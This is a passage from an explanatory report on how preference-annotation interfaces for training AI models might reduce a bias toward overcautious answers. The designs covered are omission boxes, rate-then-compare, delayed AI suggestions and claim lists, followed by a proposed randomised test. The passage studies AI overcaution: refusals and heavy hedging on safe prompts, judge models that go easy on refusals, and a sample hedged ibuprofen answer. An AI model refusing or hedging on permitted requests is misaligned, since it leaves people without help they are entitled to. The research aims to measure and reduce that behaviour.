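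This is the best evidence that recording excess caution can limit it in a trained model. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the omission box, because the second reward also used written explanations and annotations for the same prompt, and the instructions to the judging model warned against rewarding a vague draft just for being private. To isolate that effect, the researchers would have to train the same kind of reward with and without the box's labels. They also collected all the annotations on one screen, so the results can't show whether the box changed which draft annotators preferred.

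### Rating each answer before comparing them

Developers can have annotators rate each answer on its own before comparing the two. The annotator then gives a refusal a low mark for usefulness before having any reason to defend it as the safer answer.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, used this order to train a search assistant for RedNote, a Chinese social platform. Annotators first score each answer for basic requirements such as safety, format and whether the sources support it. Then they compare the answers side by side for overall quality. The researchers keep the two kinds of judgement apart in training, where

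reward = score for basic requirements × score for usefulness

If two answers meet every basic requirement, the more useful one wins. The first score, which covers those requirements, is an average that drops steeply when any one of them fails, so a useful but unsafe answer still does badly. One requirement is to refuse when the search finds no evidence, so the scoring should reward some refusals but not others.

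When Wu and colleagues tested the assistant on real users, 1.03% more sessions lasted long enough to count as useful, and repeat searches fell by 2.81%. They tested the whole system and didn't compare rate-then-compare with another way of collecting labels, so it's unclear how much that method contributed to the gains.

In *SAM Audio* (2025), a paper on a model that separates sounds, evaluators scored two recordings side by side and also said which they preferred. They agreed with each other more than evaluators who only compared or only rated, but the combined task took about two minutes per item, against one minute for a plain comparison. Evaluators also scored a recording lower when it appeared beside a better one. To score a cautious answer independently, annotators would have to finish rating it before they saw the other answer.

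Some researchers instead ask for an overall choice before the detailed questions. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, people first chose the recording they preferred overall, or answered "both good" or "both bad". The software locked that answer before showing six detailed questions. The researchers wanted to get an immediate reaction and stop people from inventing reasons for it afterwards.

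Which order better reduces the bias toward cautious answers probably depends on the questions. Starting with a question about harmful advice, as on InstructGPT's screen, may make the annotator think about danger, while starting with whether the answer leaves out something the user needs should have the opposite effect. Both orders are easy to build, so a developer could try them on the same pairs of answers.

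### Committing before seeing an AI's analysis

Language models increasingly help annotators, and they could pass on their own bias toward cautious answers. GPT-4o and Llama 3 judged ethical refusals much less harshly than Arena users did. If annotators see a model's opinion before forming their own, their labels may partly reflect the model's opinion.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this kind of influence in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who tagged quotations from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some workers saw tags suggested by a language model, and others saw none. Those who saw suggestions adopted so many that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly.

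The suggestions didn't save time either. On the main dataset, workers took 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although some of the increase came from an extra question about the suggestions. Workers felt more confident with the suggestions even though they were relying more on somebody else's answer, which is a reason to be wary of confidence as a sign of quality.

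PrivacyAlign's interface hides its AI analysis until the annotator has submitted every label and an explanation. It then shows which facts appear in each draft, but not whether they should, and lets annotators revise their labels. This order should help annotators catch overlooked details with less risk of shifting their first judgement, though they may still take the list of facts as a hint. Keeping both versions of each label would show whether revisions tend to favour the more cautious draft.

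Wu and colleagues had one group score answers without seeing the AI's reasoning and another group score them after seeing it. When the groups disagreed, senior experts made the final decision. This takes roughly twice as much labour, but it shows the AI's influence on every item.

### Breaking answers into claims

Long answers are hard to compare, and tired annotators may judge them by length or tone instead. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that breaks each answer into short claims. GPT-4 splits the sentences, and other software estimates how relevant each claim is to the question. Less relevant claims appear in paler grey. Lines labelled with keywords connect similar claims in the two answers. The annotator can still read the full text and still finishes by picking one answer (*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, 2026).

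In the main experiment, 160 people each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary screen.

| | Ordinary screen | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the earlier label | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Time per comparison | Baseline | 18 seconds longer on average |

Among the 138 participants who expressed some uncertainty, the gain was 6.4 points. Several participants wrote that the claims made them more confident, while others found the extra information distracting on simple questions.

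Shi and colleagues call these matches "accuracy", but the choices they counted as correct were labels from Anthropic's early helpfulness data. If the original annotators favoured humble answers because of their instructions, a participant who did the same would count as accurate. The result therefore shows better agreement with earlier annotators, but it doesn't show that bias fell. It also comes from only ten pairs of answers.

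The researchers removed pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, to avoid rewarding a preference for long answers. This made the test fairer but excluded many comparisons where padding would matter most, such as a short, direct answer against a long one full of warnings.

Decomposition could affect caution in either direction. Answer B about ibuprofen would become something like this:

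- It may be fine for some people to take both.
- Everyone's health is different.
- These medicines can have serious side effects.
- Consult a doctor or pharmacist first.

Only B's first claim answers the question. If the software greyed out the other three, annotators would easily see how little B contains. If it instead judged side effects highly relevant, B would appear to make four good points. A hedge could also weaken or disappear when a model rewrites the sentence, although Shi and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep to the original words. They accept that DxHF is poorly suited to judging tone, which is a large part of what makes a hedge irritating.

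A simpler way to get detailed feedback is to ask people to name the fault, as PrivacyAlign does. A comment like "Doesn't say whether I can take both" is more useful than a vote against Answer B, because a developer can tell that the problem is missing information rather than rudeness.

### Benefits and costs compared

| Design | Problem it targets | What researchers found | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
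| Tie, "both bad" or "unsure" | Choices by people with no preference | Better results in image-quality tests | Fewer decisive labels, and possible low effort |
| Strength of preference | Weak preferences counting as much as strong ones | Strong choices seemed more stable in a small sample | Discarded data |
| Support and opposition sliders | Hidden hesitation | Agreement of 0.79, against 0.67 for two options | Two to three hours of training for annotators |
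| Separate helpfulness and safety labels | One vote that mixes two judgements | Ji and colleagues show how one pair can get opposite labels | More questions, and a trade-off for the developer to set |
| Boxes for leaks and omissions | Excess caution that nobody records | Models withheld less when the reward used all annotations, but other things differed too | Written reasons, and little agreement on omissions |
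| Ratings before a comparison | Judgements that depend on the other answer | More agreement in *SAM Audio* | About twice the time |
| Commitment before AI help | Copying a model's opinion | Early suggestions changed labels | A second round of review |
| Lists of claims | Skimming long answers | Matches with earlier labels rose by 4.7 points | 18 seconds per comparison |

The omission box looks like the most promising choice for a developer worried about evasive answers, and adding a tie button is the easiest way to improve a forced choice, but neither recommendation is based on a direct test.

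### A randomised test

Such a test would take annotators from one pool, assign them at random to different formats, and show every group the same pairs. Four formats would cover the main ideas:

1. A forced choice between A and B.
2. The same choice with "equal", "both bad" and "unsure" added. Anyone who uses one of these then says which answer they would pick if they had to.
3. Questions about whether each answer does harm and whether it omits something necessary, followed by a forced choice.
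4. Lists of claims, followed by a forced choice.

The first, third and fourth groups end with the same buttons, so a difference between them can't come from how the researchers count ties. In the second format, the follow-up question makes a tie slower than a choice, which removes most of the incentive to pick a tie to save effort.

Everything else should stay the same, including hourly pay and the general instructions. The software should place answers on the left or right at random. Annotators should repeat some pairs a week later as a baseline.

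The outcomes would be the win rates of refusals and hedged answers, on safe and unsafe prompts separately:

| Pair | Safe prompt | Unsafe prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal against a full answer | Refusal should lose | Refusal should win |
| Hedged against plain wording of the same answer | Hedge should lose if the evidence is firm | Both are harmful, so neither deserves to win |

Experts would have to decide beforehand which prompts are safe and how firm the evidence is. Otherwise the researchers would count useful hedges as mistakes.

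The second format also lets researchers check which way undecided annotators lean when they have to choose. With the same invented counts as before, splitting the ties evenly gives the cautious answer 47%. If it wins 55% in the forced-choice group, undecided annotators probably lean toward caution, and if it wins 40%, they probably lean the other way.

The earlier estimate of nearly 1,600 judgements per group, for a five-point change from 50%, assumed that the judgements were independent. The test needs more because choices by the same annotator tend to be similar. If each annotator judges 40 pairs of one type, and differences between annotators account for 5% of the variation in choices, the estimate must be multiplied by 1 + 39 × 0.05, or 2.95. Each format then needs about 4,700 judgements from 118 annotators. At 90 seconds per judgement and £10 an hour, wages for all four formats would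 cost about £4,700 for one type of pair and less than £20,000 for all four types. That is a small fraction of Lambert's figure for even a small preference-data contract.

A format reduces needless caution if it makes refusals lose more often on safe prompts while they still win on unsafe ones. If refusals lose more often on both, the format has only made annotators more permissive. The researchers should then train a reward model on each group's labels and compare how the models score new refusals, because a difference of a few points between formats can become much larger in the finished model.
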